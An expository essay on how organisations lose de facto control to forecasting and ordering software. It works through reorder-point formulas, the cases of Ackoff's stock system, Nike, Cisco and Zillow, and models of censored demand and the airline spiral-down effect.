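# Gradual Loss of De Facto Control to Automated Forecasts and Advice

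## Formal control, de facto control and the forecast behind an order

Many shops, warehouses and factories use software to work out how much stock to buy. The program forecasts how much of each item customers will want, compares the forecast with the stock on hand and proposes an order. An employee called a buyer then approves, changes or rejects the order. Suppose one buyer is responsible for several thousand items and has never changed or rejected an order. That buyer formally decides what the company orders, but in practice the company orders whatever the program proposes.

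Formal control is the recognised right to make or veto a decision. De facto control is the actual power to determine what happens, whoever holds the formal right. An organisation can keep all its formal control and still gradually lose de facto control because the people who hold the right stop exercising it. The advice system involved can be quite simple. The term here covers any software that forecasts or recommends and leaves the action to a person or another program, from a spreadsheet for reordering bolts to an AI model that helps a board with its strategy.

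Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model the split between formal and de facto control with a superior who has the right to choose a project and a subordinate who can only suggest one. The superior finds out what the candidate projects are worth with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. Given what she knows, this is no mistake, because a blind pick could turn out much worse and his favourite is worth, on average, some fraction α of B to her. Her expected payoff is therefore EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the disutility of her effort. The second term is her expected payoff from approving his choices while uninformed. With E at 0.1 and e at 0.9, the organisation carries out a project in 91 cases out of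 100, and in 81 of those the subordinate chose it.

Aghion and Tirole's model fits the buyer fairly well if software takes the subordinate's place. They name overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority downwards, and a buyer with thousands of items to order by Friday faces both. But the subordinate in the model favours projects that benefit him, while an ordering program has no self-interest. Instead, it matters how well the program's assumptions fit the company's circumstances, and that fit can worsen without anyone intending it or gaining from it.

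De facto control may also lie with someone whose involvement ended long ago. In *Management Misinformation Systems*, Ackoff (1967) warned that managers who cannot evaluate their computer systems give much of the control of the organisation to the people who design and operate them. A consultant who typed a delivery time into a supplier record eight years ago may determine more of this week's order than the buyer who approves it.

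Recent writing on AI also distinguishes formal from de facto control. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) defines authority as permission to turn a recommendation into a consequential decision, and adds that effective influence can differ from authority. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), reviewers need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse. The buyer can refuse, but may not have adequate information, competence or time.

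### Reliance, dependence and unnoticed dependence

A perfect record of approvals is weak evidence that a buyer relies on the forecast, because the buyer may have checked every order and found it right. Reliance means acting on a system's output without checking it independently. The test is whether the decision would change if the forecast changed for no good reason, since a careful buyer would also follow a forecast that had changed for a good one. For example, if the forecast for umbrellas triples overnight because of a data error, a buyer who relies on the system will approve a tripled order that a check would have stopped. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar test for the decisions that AI developers reserve for people, which is to plant flawed proposals from AI agents and count how many the staff override.

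Reliance on advice is usually easier to measure in a laboratory, where the standard method is to have a person give an answer, see some advice and answer again. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures based on this method. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move from their first answer towards the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who would have ordered 300 units, sees a recommendation of 500 and settles on 450 has moved three quarters of the way, a weight of 0.75. Both measures require a first answer. A buyer who opens the proposal before thinking about the item never forms one, so neither measure would work on an ordinary day's approvals.

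An organisation depends on a system if it could not decide about as well without it in the time available. A corner shop with forty products might rely on the system without depending on it, accepting every proposed order but still managing with a notebook after a crash. Dependence without reliance is also possible. Buyers for a chain with 20,000 items might check each proposal with some care and still be unable to produce the whole set from scratch by Monday, because one minute of thought per item would take 333 hours.

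Dependence is unnoticed when those responsible have not recognised it or cannot name the assumptions it rests on. An assumption here is a condition that must hold for a forecast or ordering rule to be right, such as a constant delivery time. The test is to ask them what the system assumes. A head of purchasing may know that the supply chain would stop working without its software but not know which delivery times the software uses. This still counts as unnoticed dependence, because nobody is checking the assumptions that could be wrong. Ackoff thought that well-meaning designers caused this by making their systems as unobtrusive as possible and assuring managers that they only needed to know how to use them.

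### When reliance is reasonable

Relying on these systems can still be reasonable. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes what philosophers call the track-record argument, which holds that if a system reliably outperforms you on some kind of question, you do best to adopt its answers outright, because mixing in your own opinion risks making them less accurate.

A buyer who forecasts less accurately than a program can still improve on the program's forecast. Suppose the program's forecast errors have a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 20 units and the buyer's have one of 40, and both sets of errors are unbiased and uncorrelated with each other. A weighted average that gives four fifths of the weight to the program has errors with a standard deviation of about 18, which beats the program alone. But a buyer who works from the same sales records will tend to make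 similar errors to the program's. Once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5, the best weight for the buyer's forecast is zero. The buyer's judgement is worth adding when it draws on information that the program lacks, and otherwise the buyer may as well sign the order unchanged.

Lange reaches a similar rule by different reasoning. A reliable system's output should count as a strong reason alongside the user's own. The user should defer by default, but hold back when the question lies outside the system's validated domain, when there is evidence of bias or recurring error, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when the user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. The last exception applies when a supplier calls to warn a buyer of a port strike. But most of these exceptions require some knowledge of the system. A buyer cannot tell that an item falls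 outside the validated domain without knowing what that domain is, or that a phone call adds new information without knowing what data the program reads. People who cannot state what their system assumes have therefore lost much of their ability to tell whether their reliance on it is still reasonable.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets a stricter standard, defining appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. This standard suits stock ordering less well than tasks with known right answers, because a forecast of 100 followed by sales of 112 is neither correct nor incorrect, and a buyer who follows a sound forecast and then has a bad week has not obviously done anything wrong. It seems better to ask whether the buyer had good grounds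 for following the forecast. People can over-rely through automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of searching for information themselves. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that this bias can arise even where a person keeps formal authority. People can also under-rely through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people.

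### Control of an order and control of a goal

A company could hand over every order and still be in control, according to the definition in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). The definition is meant to work outside engineering. Engineers describe control as manipulating an input to make an output behave, but a political party or a school teacher can be in control without physical levers. By this definition, a person or group is in control when it can set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and can reliably achieve them. A shepherd with a dog, for example, controls the herd without directing each sheep. Control in this sense requires an ability to revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and subordinate parts whose goals do not conflict with those of the whole.

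By that standard, a retailer that wants full shelves and reliably gets them is in control, even if no person has chosen an order quantity in years. De facto control is narrower and concerns who or what settles a particular decision. Either can exist without the other. Buyers who work out every order by hand and constantly run out of stock have de facto control of the orders, while the retailer has no control of the goal. Chin and colleagues allow for this, since they hold that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. They also regard delegation as harmless when the delegate is reliable and the skill it displaces matters only in limited contexts. They cite randomised trials by Liu and colleagues as a case where those conditions failed. People who practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning solved 57% of the test problems, against 73%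 for people who had never had the assistant.

"Reliably" is hard to judge from past results. A retailer's shelves may have stayed full only because delivery has always taken four weeks. Chin and colleagues require whoever or whatever makes the decisions to have a good model of the environment, but full shelves are weak evidence of one if the environment has not yet changed. They also let whoever sets the goal decide what counts as reliable, so their definition doesn't specify when the retailer should start worrying. The retailer can at least ask what the system assumes and check those assumptions before the shelves are empty.

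### From forecast to order

An ordering program has to know when to act. If it waits for an empty shelf, customers go without for the whole delivery time; if it acts too early, money sits in the warehouse. The usual solution is a reorder point, the stock level at which the program places a new order. It equals the expected demand over the delivery time plus safety stock, an extra quantity in case demand runs high:

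reorder point = μL + zσ√L

Here μ is average weekly demand, σ is the standard deviation of weekly demand, L is the delivery time in weeks and z is a safety factor that reflects how cautious the company wants to be. The formula uses a square root because weeks of high and low demand partly cancel out. If the weeks are independent, their variances add, so a weekly standard deviation of 30 becomes √(4 × 30²) = 60 over four weeks rather than 120. A safety factor of 1.65 covers about 95% of delivery periods if demand follows the normal, bell-shaped curve.

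For an item with average demand of 100 units a week, a standard deviation of 30, a four-week delivery time and a safety factor of 1.65, the reorder point is 400 + 1.65 × 30 × √4 = 499 units. The program adds up the units on the shelf and on order. When the total falls to 499, it proposes another order and shows the buyer the quantity and a button to approve it.

If delivery actually takes six weeks, the reorder point should be 600 + 1.65 × 30 × √6, or about 721. The program still reorders at 499, when it has roughly five weeks of stock left. The chance that the stock lasts until delivery falls from 95% to about 8%, and the average shortfall is a little over 100 units, a full week's sales. A planner might raise the safety factor to compensate, but with the delivery time still set at four weeks, it would have to go from 1.65 to about 5.35 to reach 721. The reorder point is 222 units too low,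 and 200 of those units are expected demand for the two extra weeks.

The delivery time is only one of the things behind the number. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| What 499 takes for granted | Suppose instead | Reorder point needed |
|---|---|---|
| Demand averages 100 a week | It has grown to 120 | 579 |
| The weekly standard deviation is 30 | It is 45 | 549 |
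| Delivery takes four weeks | It takes six | 721 |
| Delivery time never varies | It averages four weeks, with a standard deviation of one | 592 |
| Each week's demand is independent of the next | All four weeks rise and fall together | 598 |
| The program checks stock continuously | It checks weekly, so stock may have to last five weeks | 611 |
| Covering 95% of delivery periods is enough | The company wants 99% | 540 |

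The formula also relies on assumptions that do not appear in it. One is that past sales equal past demand, which is wrong when demand is censored (sales records miss the customers who found the shelf empty). Another is that the stock record is accurate, which is wrong when there is phantom stock (units in the record that are not on the shelf). The formula also assumes that the supplier ships orders complete and that next month will resemble last year. A buyer cannot tell any of this from the number 499. Two wrong entries can also cancel out. An item that really sells 63 a week and takes six weeks to arrive also needs a reorder point of 499, so well-filled shelves do not confirm that the item sells 100 a week or arrives in four weeks.

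The evidence on how often a stale entry like this does damage, and on whether anyone catches it, is very uneven. Company cases include sums of money and named causes, and they show that such failures happen and how. They are a poor guide to frequency, because people write up disasters far more readily than quiet years. Mathematical models show what would follow if people and systems behaved in certain ways, but not whether they do. Field records from ordering systems cover real buyers with real money at stake and allow a count of overrides and their results, but buyers choose which orders to change, and those orders differ from the rest. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning good and bad advice at random, though usually in short tasks where the participants have little to lose. Surveys and usage figures can show how many people consult general-purpose AI, but seldom whether they checked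 the answer. The largest claim is that dependence across many organisations could add up to a lasting loss of human control. Nobody has observed this directly, so the case for it has to rest on argument from the smaller findings.

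## Company cases of costly errors in stock systems

### Ackoff's thirty parts

Some time before 1967, the chairman of a medium-sized company asked Ackoff to look into a funding request from one of its larger divisions. About a year earlier, the division had installed a computer system to control production and stock, and had spent about $2 million on equipment. It now wanted to replace that equipment with newly announced machines costing several times as much, and its request included a long written justification. The chairman admitted that he knew nothing about such matters and wanted to know whether to believe the justification.

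The division briefed Ackoff in detail on the system, which was large but fairly simple. Each part had a reorder point and a maximum stock level. The computer tracked the stock, ordered a part when it fell to its reorder point, and printed reports on the state of the stores and on its own actions. It took account of the delivery time and the maximum when setting the size of each order. Since the computer placed orders itself, the managers' formal control was limited to the right to change its rules or go back to ordering by hand.

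Ackoff first asked whether many parts had been above the new maximum when the system started. Many had, so he asked for a list of about thirty and some graph paper. These parts made a good test because stock that starts above its maximum should fall for a long time before the computer orders more, so an early order would stand out on a graph.

With the help of the system's designer, Ackoff went through volumes of old daily reports and plotted the stock of the first part on the list. The computer had ordered more when the stock came down to the maximum. The designer was surprised and said Ackoff had found one of the system's few errors by sheer luck. As they kept plotting, they saw that the computer had repeatedly reordered the part too early, so its stock never fell much below the maximum. The program was treating the maximum as the reorder point, and it did so for more than half of the parts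 on the list. Luck is a poor explanation for this, because if one part in a hundred had the fault, a random list of thirty would contain no faulty parts about three times in four.

As a hypothetical example of the mistake's effect, suppose the factory uses 100 units of a part each week, the reorder point is 200, the maximum is 1,000 and the supplier refills the bin at once. Under the intended rule, stock falls from 1,000 to 200 over eight weeks, then the computer orders 800 units. Average stock is 600. If the program instead reorders every week, it tops the bin up from 900 to 1,000 each time, and average stock is about 950. The company then holds 58% more of the part than it intended and places eight orders every eight weeks instead of one. If the bin had started with 1,400 units, the program would have placed its first order after twelve weeks under the intended rule and after four under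 the faulty one.

The forecast of 100 units a week in this example is exactly right. Ackoff found the fault in an ordering rule, and the division could have forecast the use of every part perfectly and still bought too much. The case is therefore poor evidence about forecasting but better evidence about control, because an error in a program determined what the division bought and nobody there knew, including the designer. This complicates Ackoff's warning that managers hand control to the people who design and operate their systems, since the designer could hardly steer the division's purchases with a rule whose real effect came as a surprise.

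Next Ackoff asked about paired parts, such as matched nuts and bolts, which the factory used only with each other. Withdrawals of the two should roughly match on any day. He and the staff checked the previous day's figures for a list of pairs, and more than half differed widely, which nobody could explain. This fault was in the records, so correcting the reorder rule would not have fixed it. If 100 bolts leave the storeroom and the computer records 60, it still counts the other 40 as stock. However, one day's figures are weak evidence, since a worker might collect the bolts in the afternoon and the nuts the next morning, and Ackoff mentions no check over a longer period.

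By the end of the day he had estimated that the new system was costing almost $150,000 a month more than the hand system it had replaced, mostly in excess stock. Over a year that comes to $1.8 million, nearly the price of the equipment. He recommended that the company redesign the system as soon as possible and hold off on buying the new machines. Those machines would have placed the same early orders unless somebody corrected the program.

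The $150,000 figure deserves some caution. Ackoff called his calculations quick and dirty and did not explain how he valued the excess. If he meant the cost of holding it (interest, space, parts going out of date) and that cost ran at 2% a month, the surplus parts would have been worth about $7.5 million. If he meant money spent on building up stocks, the division could have recovered much of it by using up the parts. He was also the only witness to publish the story, left the company unnamed, and told it to support a thesis. In the same paper, he admits caricaturing another case to make his point clear. He also chose his thirty parts from those that had started with too much stock, so "more than half" may not apply to the whole storeroom.

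### Why the managers had not asked

Anyone who knew what a reorder point was could have asked these questions, and the daily reports had contained the answers for months. Ackoff argues that the managers felt incompetent to question a computer. The designers had assured them that they did not need to understand the system, which left them unable to judge it and often afraid to try in case they showed their ignorance in public. The chairman, who admitted his ignorance, got the system checked, but he did so because of a bill for equipment, not because anyone had noticed the problem with the stock.

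The fault also gave nobody on the factory floor a reason to complain. In the invented example, the bin never falls below 900 units, while the intended rule would let it fall to 200. Workers would complain the same morning if the assembly line ran out of bolts, but a surplus doesn't disrupt their work.

The format of stock reports could also hide the problem. Ackoff had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages that circulated among managers, though he did not say at which company. A page might list a part with 960 units in stock and a maximum of 1,000, which looks normal. The pattern appears only when someone tracks one part over many days of reports, which is what the graph paper was for.

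Ackoff added that the managers would never have let a hand-operated system get so far out of their control. This is harder to accept, partly because of another example in his paper. At one company, staff decided whether to make or buy a part when it first entered stock, and never reviewed the decision. Some of these decisions had stood for as long as twenty years, and Ackoff does not blame a computer for it. Managers can evidently neglect decisions even when no software is involved. A computer may make them more embarrassed to ask questions, since a manager who would ask a clerk why he was ordering bolts for a full bin might hesitate to ask a programmer. It can also spread an error further, because a faulty program can order every part it handles too early, where a careless clerk would do so with only some.

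Ackoff used the case to reject the claim that a manager needs to know only how to use a system, not how it works. He argued that companies should train their managers to evaluate a system before installing it, and he wanted managers to compare the results of their decisions with recorded predictions. One good counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that understanding is unnecessary, but his rule against installing a system without training is much stronger. Defending it would require evidence of how often untrained managers make serious mistakes and how much they gain from their systems in the meantime.

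Fifty years later, Lyytinen and Grover (2017), in *Management Misinformation Systems: A Time to Revisit?*, argued that managers could no longer do what Ackoff asked of them. His stock system was fairly isolated software whose logic a manager could learn. A modern company's software links so many activities that no manager can follow it all. Lyytinen and Grover think managers should instead judge a system by its results and ask hard questions about its assumptions, including those about cause and effect. In one of their examples, a call centre manager may not understand the model that reassigns phone lines among staff as calls come in, but can still compare the efficiency of different models.

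This view is closer to Ackoff's than it first appears. By his own account, he never read the program. He compared its results with what the rule should have produced, so he had to know the rule's purpose but not how anyone had coded it. The two positions differ on another piece of advice from Lyytinen and Grover, that managers who have to move fast should find business rules that work without spending too much time on why they work. Following that advice could have gone badly at Ackoff's division. The system kept the factory very well supplied with parts and failed only on the amount of money tied up in stock. A manager needs some idea of how a stock system can go wrong to think of checking that amount.

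### Nike's missing orders, 2000 to 2001

Nike's trouble with its planning software is better documented because shareholders sued. Retailers ordered most of Nike's American footwear five to six months ahead, but Nike placed some factory orders before retailers had committed, and it needed forecasts for these. It bought software from a company called i2 to predict demand and plan production, and began using it with live data in June 2000.

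A federal judge's opinion in *In Re Nike, Inc. Securities Litigation* (King, 2002) records the shareholders' account of what happened next. They alleged that the system sent double orders to Asia for millions of unpopular shoes, such as the Air Garnett II, ordered too few of popular ones, such as the Air Force One, and lost order data after six to eight weeks, so Nike could not tell what it had ordered. *Nike Rebounds*, a retrospective in the trade magazine CIO that drew on the court documents, added as causes that the forecasting program and the production planner followed different business rules and stored data in different formats, and that the number of products often made the system crash.

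Nike wrongly assumed that its record of its own orders was complete. Its manufacturing cycle took nine months, so an order that disappeared from the record after eight weeks would be missing for months before the shoes arrived. Anyone relying on the record would think that too few shoes were coming and might well order them again. Neither account attributes the double orders to the lost data, but lost data could cause them.

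According to the complaint, the two managers in charge of the installation at Nike had protested to i2 before the launch that the programs did not work together and could not handle the number of products. By November 2000 consultants were building databases to bypass parts of the software, and Nike says it had fixed the problems by then. Investors heard about the problems on 26 February 2001, some eight months after the launch. The lawsuit was about how much senior executives knew in the meantime. King dismissed the complaint because it did not connect what the installation managers knew to the senior executives, but he allowed the shareholders to file a new one. The people who worked with the software were thus aware that Nike depended on it, though their superiors may not have been.

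In its *Form 8-K* (2001), a notice to investors, Nike cut its expected earnings for the quarter from between 50 and 55 cents a share to between 34 and 38, a difference of around $45 million across about 275 million shares. The chairman, Philip Knight, mentioned both weak American footwear sales and the new planning systems, but he cited weak sales to explain why Nike had already expected a flat quarter. The chief financial officer blamed the further shortfall on the planning systems. A company may prefer to blame software rather than admit that its shoes have become less popular. In its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2001), Nike blamed both lower demand and the supply disruption for a 4.2% fall in American footwear sales over the year, without saying how much was due to each.

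Executives at i2 blamed the way Nike had customised the software. Nike admitted to CIO that it had trained its planners too little before the launch. One of its executives said the company had felt falsely secure about the i2 installation because it was so much smaller than the wider overhaul it belonged to. CIO also raises a more basic objection, that software for predicting demand never suited a business that gets its customers to commit months ahead. Nike did move most of its shoe planning to a system based more on orders and invoices in the spring of 2001. Still, bad installation looks like the larger cause, because the system ignored some orders and sent others twice, so even a perfect forecast would have been little use.

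### Cisco's double orders, 2001

In 2000 Cisco, which made most of the routers that direct traffic across the internet, could not make them fast enough. In April 2001 it announced that quarterly revenue would fall by about 30% from $6.7 billion and that it expected to write off some $2.5 billion of excess stock (Cisco, 2001). The final charge was $2.25 billion. According to *Exhibit 13* (2001), part of Cisco's annual report, the company based its purchases on forecasts of demand. After earlier shortages it had stocked up on components that took a long time to arrive and had promised to buy more, and then demand fell suddenly. Cisco based the write-down on a newer forecast that the surplus would not be used, but within a quarter it had reversed $187 million of the charge.

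Cisco wrongly assumed that demand would not collapse. "We never built models to anticipate something of this magnitude," the chief executive, John Chambers, told analysts, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco’s Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (2001). Cisco's forecasts may also have counted each order as a separate customer. Suppose 1,000 customers want one router each, and 300 of them order from two distributors, planning to cancel whichever order is slower. Cisco sees 1,300 orders. The longer the wait, the more customers do this, so apparent demand grows fastest when routers are scarcest. When supply catches up, customers cancel their duplicate orders, and new orders fall at the same time.

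Armony and Plambeck (2005), in *The Impact of Duplicate Orders on Demand Estimation and Capacity Investment*, modeled a manufacturer selling through two distributors. They proved that a manufacturer unaware of duplicate orders will overestimate demand. It may build too little capacity in the short term, but in the long run, with stable demand, it builds too much. They concluded that estimation errors had caused Cisco's write-off and that the downturn was not solely to blame. The model shows how such an error could arise, but it cannot be used to determine how many of Cisco's orders were duplicates. A former Cisco manager told the Los Angeles Times that some customers had ordered two or three times over, but he had left the company in 1999, before the worst of the shortage.

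Customers and distributors knew about any duplicate orders, and Cisco could have asked them. Its executives also had nearly a year of public warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times, including the collapse of internet companies whose business had supported some of Cisco's biggest customers. Orders weakened in mid-December 2000, about four months before the write-down. Yet in February, according to CIOL's *Cisco Q2 earnings sales miss expectations*, Cisco still expected sales for the financial year to grow by about 40%. They grew by 18%. Chambers had meanwhile assured investors that Cisco's systems could forecast demand with almost scientific precision, as Dataquest's *Cisco’s Comeback* recounts.

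Cisco's revenue fell by almost a third in three months, which would have left any company that had ordered parts well ahead with some surplus. But Cisco's managers had also chosen to hold more stock. A former engineer said the company had abandoned its practice of keeping little in reserve and deluded itself into building for insatiable demand. Critics thought the pressure to grow fast enough to justify the share price had blinded it. If they were right, the executives still had de facto control and were using the forecasts to support what they already wanted to do, which would make Cisco a weak example of control passing to a system.

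Vicor, a smaller company hit by the same downturn, is a better example. It makes power converters for circuit boards, and in 1993 it had built its own forecasting program, which projected past sales forward in a straight line. According to CIO's *Future Results Not Guaranteed*, executives relied on the program alone to predict demand. It worked reasonably well while demand rose steadily, but in 2001 shipments collapsed and Vicor was left with a huge surplus. The company's chief information officer later explained that no such software works well when the future stops resembling the past. Years of steady growth had given people little reason to question the program's main assumption, which was that the resemblance would continue.

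### Zillow's houses, 2021

Zillow, an American property website, lost money on a stock of houses. From 2018 it bought houses from their owners, repaired them and tried to resell them within a few months, using computer forecasts of the resale price to help set its offers. In November 2021 it announced it was closing this business. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million for the third quarter, warned of further losses of at least $240 million in the fourth, and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff.

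Zillow had assumed it could predict house prices several months ahead accurately enough to trade on. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. Even if its forecasts are right on average, a company can lose money because sellers choose whether to accept its offers. Suppose two houses are each worth $300,000, and the company offers $280,000 for one and $320,000 for the other. The average offer is right, but only the second owner sells, and the company overpays by $20,000. It is unclear how much of Zillow's loss arose this way.

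The staff who compared resale prices with the forecasts were best placed to notice a problem, but they could check a forecast only after the house sold. In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought about three times as many houses as it sold, so they could not yet check most of its recent forecasts. When Zillow paused new purchases in October, it blamed a shortage of workers to carry out repairs. About two weeks later it blamed the difficulty of forecasting. The Wall Street Journal then reported that managers eager for growth had raised offers above the values estimated by the company's algorithm and analysts. If that is right, Zillow might have lost less by following its forecasts more closely. The housing market cannot explain everything either, since a competitor, Opendoor, kept buying houses through the same months.

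### Which failures become cases

These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often, because companies don't have to disclose all of them. According to CIO, a failure usually becomes public when a software fault disrupts a core part of the business and the loss grows until the company has to tell investors, after which newspapers report it. A company that loses less, or has no outside shareholders, can keep quiet. The public knows about Ackoff's division only because the chairman happened to consult a professor who wrote about it.

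Successes with stock systems are rarely reported. Companies spent $19 billion on forecasting and other supply-chain software in 2002, according to *Future Results Not Guaranteed*, and most of that spending led to no news story. Newspapers don't report an ordinary week of automated ordering at Amazon. The few successes in print tend to appear alongside failures. The same article mentions that Scotts, a lawn-care company, improved the accuracy of its forecasts by more than 30% in a year by using sales data from shop tills. Nike's supply chain also did well later. Baseline quotes Nike's chief financial officer as crediting tighter supply and cleaner stocks with three quarters of an improvement in gross margins.

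Surveys give a slightly better idea of frequency. *Future Results Not Guaranteed* cites one in which 45% of 196 senior executives said supply-chain technology had failed to meet their expectations. But an executive can be disappointed by a system that still orders better than the staff did before. Of the four main cases here, only Ackoff's includes a comparison with the method the system replaced. For Nike, Cisco and Zillow, there is a loss but no estimate of what the company would have lost without the software. Before its overhaul, Nike was running 27 poorly connected order systems around the world.

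Figures and details also change as people retell a case. The shareholders alleged that Nike had ordered up to $90 million of unwanted shoes and fallen $80 million to $100 million short of popular ones. *Future Results Not Guaranteed* reports that Nike lost $180 million in sales, apparently by adding the unwanted shoes to the missing ones. The complaint put the cost of the i2 system at $400 million, but Nike said that i2 accounted for $10 million of a $500 million project. *Future Results Not Guaranteed* also says court records show that executives held no meetings to review the forecasts. King's summary of the complaint includes weekly management meetings on whether Nike was meeting demand, so the two accounts give different impressions of management oversight.

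Warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, and Cisco's managers had a recent reason to distrust them. In late 1999 they expected orders to drop because customers were preparing for the Y2K bug, a fault that many people feared would disable computers at the turn of the millennium. Demand grew instead, some customers waited months for their equipment, and Cisco began to build up stock.

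## How a wrong assumption stays hidden in a stock forecast

Nike, Cisco and Zillow learned that something had gone wrong because the losses appeared in their accounts, but other errors do not show up there. A company usually checks its forecasts against its own records, which depend partly on what it ordered. A shop that orders too little cannot sell more than it ordered, so its order will look about right in its sales figures.

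### Censored demand

Suppose a shop receives fresh soup every Monday and throws out any leftovers on Sunday night. Customers want 60, 100 or 140 cartons a week with equal probability, so demand averages 100. The ordering system has records of sales but not of demand. Each quarter, it sets the weekly order to the previous quarter's average weekly sales. This method relies on the assumption that sales equal demand.

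The system starts with 100 cartons a week. The shop sells 60 in a weak week and 100 in a middling one. In a strong week it also sells 100, and nobody records the other 40 cartons that customers wanted. The average of 60, 100 and 100 is 86.7, so the system cuts the stock to 86.7. The shop then sells 60, 86.7 or 86.7, which averages 77.8, and the quarter after that brings the stock down to 71.9. (Real quarters would vary around these averages.)

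While the stock S is between 60 and 100, the shop sells 60 cartons in a third of weeks and S cartons in the rest. So:

next stock = (60 + S + S) / 3 = 20 + ⅔S

The stock stops changing when S = 20 + ⅔S, which gives S = 60. Each quarter, the distance from 60 shrinks by a third, and after ten quarters the shop stocks fewer than 61 cartons.

The system's forecast equals its stock, S. In a third of weeks the forecast is too high by S − 60, and in the others it matches recorded sales, so the measured error averages (S − 60)/3. Lost sales average (100 − S)/3 + (140 − S)/3, or 80 − ⅔S.

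| Quarter | Stock | Measured forecast error | Lost sales per week | Error against true demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 8.9 | 22.2 | 31.1 |
| 3 | 77.8 | 5.9 | 28.1 | 34.1 |
| 4 | 71.9 | 4.0 | 32.1 | 36.0 |
| Limit | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The last column is the sum of the two before it, because every miss is either a leftover carton or a customer turned away. The shop records only the leftovers. A manager who followed Lyytinen and Grover's advice to judge a system by its results, and took forecast accuracy as the result, would see the system seem to improve every quarter until it looked perfect, at which point the shop would be turning away 40% of demand.

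Averaging over a longer history only slows the decline. If the system averages all its past sales instead of using only the latest quarter's, the third stock level is 82.2 rather than 77.8, but the stock still approaches 60.

Safety stock can prevent the decline. If the system stocks average recorded sales plus 1.65 standard deviations, the stock rises from 100 to 118, then 132, then past 140, where the shop can serve everyone and sales equal demand. In this example, stock declines only if the safety factor (the number of standard deviations added) is below about 0.71. But a shop that throws away its leftovers has good reason to keep the safety factor low, so censored demand is a greater danger with fresh soup than with tinned soup.

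### The spiral-down effect

Airlines can suffer a similar decline even if they record every customer. An airline that sells the same seats at a full fare and a discount fare holds some back for full-fare customers. The number it holds back is the protection level. Littlewood's rule, a standard formula, sets this level so that the probability of full-fare demand being at or below it is 1 − (discount fare ÷ full fare). With fares of 400 and 100, that probability is 75%. The last protected seat then has a 25% chance of selling for 400, which is worth the same on average as a certain 100.

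The rule assumes that full-fare demand does not depend on whether discount seats are on sale. But some travellers who would pay the full fare will take a discount seat if one is available. Cao, Kleywegt and Wang note in *Network Revenue Management under a Spiked Multinomial Logit Choice Model* that many customers in airline booking data choose the cheapest fare available.

Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, modeled an airline that ignores this over a long series of flights. Before each flight, the airline estimates full-fare demand from earlier full-fare sales and applies Littlewood's rule. They assumed that the airline forecasts well, in the sense that its estimates would converge on the true pattern in the data if that pattern settled down. They proved that, under certain conditions, the protection level still falls.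 Releasing more discount seats reduces full-fare sales, which lowers the next estimate of full-fare demand, so the airline releases even more discount seats.

*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) gives an example that can be checked by hand. A plane has 60 seats, and 50 customers want to fly. All of them would pay 400 but prefer to pay 100. The airline first reserves all 60 seats for full-fare customers and earns 20,000. It records 50 full-fare sales, so on the next flight it reserves 50 seats and offers the other ten for 100. Ten customers take them, so it records only 40 full-fare sales. The number of reserved seats keeps falling in steps of ten, and by the 257th flight everyone pays 100 and the airline earns 5,000.

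Each of those flights carries 50 passengers, so the planes look no emptier. The airline would notice the fall in revenue, but in its records people would appear to have become less willing to pay the full fare. Correcting for censored demand would not help, because each flight has ten empty seats and the airline never turns anyone away. The airline lacks information about what the discount passengers would otherwise have paid.

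Updating a wrong forecast can do more harm than leaving it alone. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in an earlier conference paper with the same title, simulated a flight with 100 seats and a discount fare worth 70% of the full fare. The best protection level was 95. Using 70, the level calculated from the airline's mistaken model, would have cost the airline some revenue. But when the airline started at 100 and adjusted the level after each flight using its own sales, the level sank to the worst possible value.

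The spiral does not always occur. In Eijken's example, if 70 customers want the 60 seats and the airline records those it turns away, the protection level rises until every seat sells at the full fare. Cooper and colleagues also analysed a case in which full-fare sales are normally distributed around the protection level. In that case, the level drifts down if the discount fare is more than half the full fare and up if it is less. These results come from models and do not measure how much any airline has lost. Kleywegt and colleagues mention that some practitioners already knew of the effect, while Eijken writes that revenue managers are usually unaware of it.

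### Stable forecasts that are still bad

The soup forecast and the fare forecast both change the data that people later use to check them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such forecasts. In one example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a borrower more interest, which makes default more likely.

In their theory, a forecast is stable if it is the most accurate one for the data it produces. Suppose a company uses forecast F, collects the resulting data and looks for the forecast that would have fitted those data best. If that is F again, F is stable, and retraining on new data will not change it. A forecast is optimal if it has the lowest error when each candidate is scored on the data that using that candidate would have produced. A company can find a stable forecast just by retraining repeatedly, but to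 find an optimal one it has to know what would have happened if it had used a different forecast.

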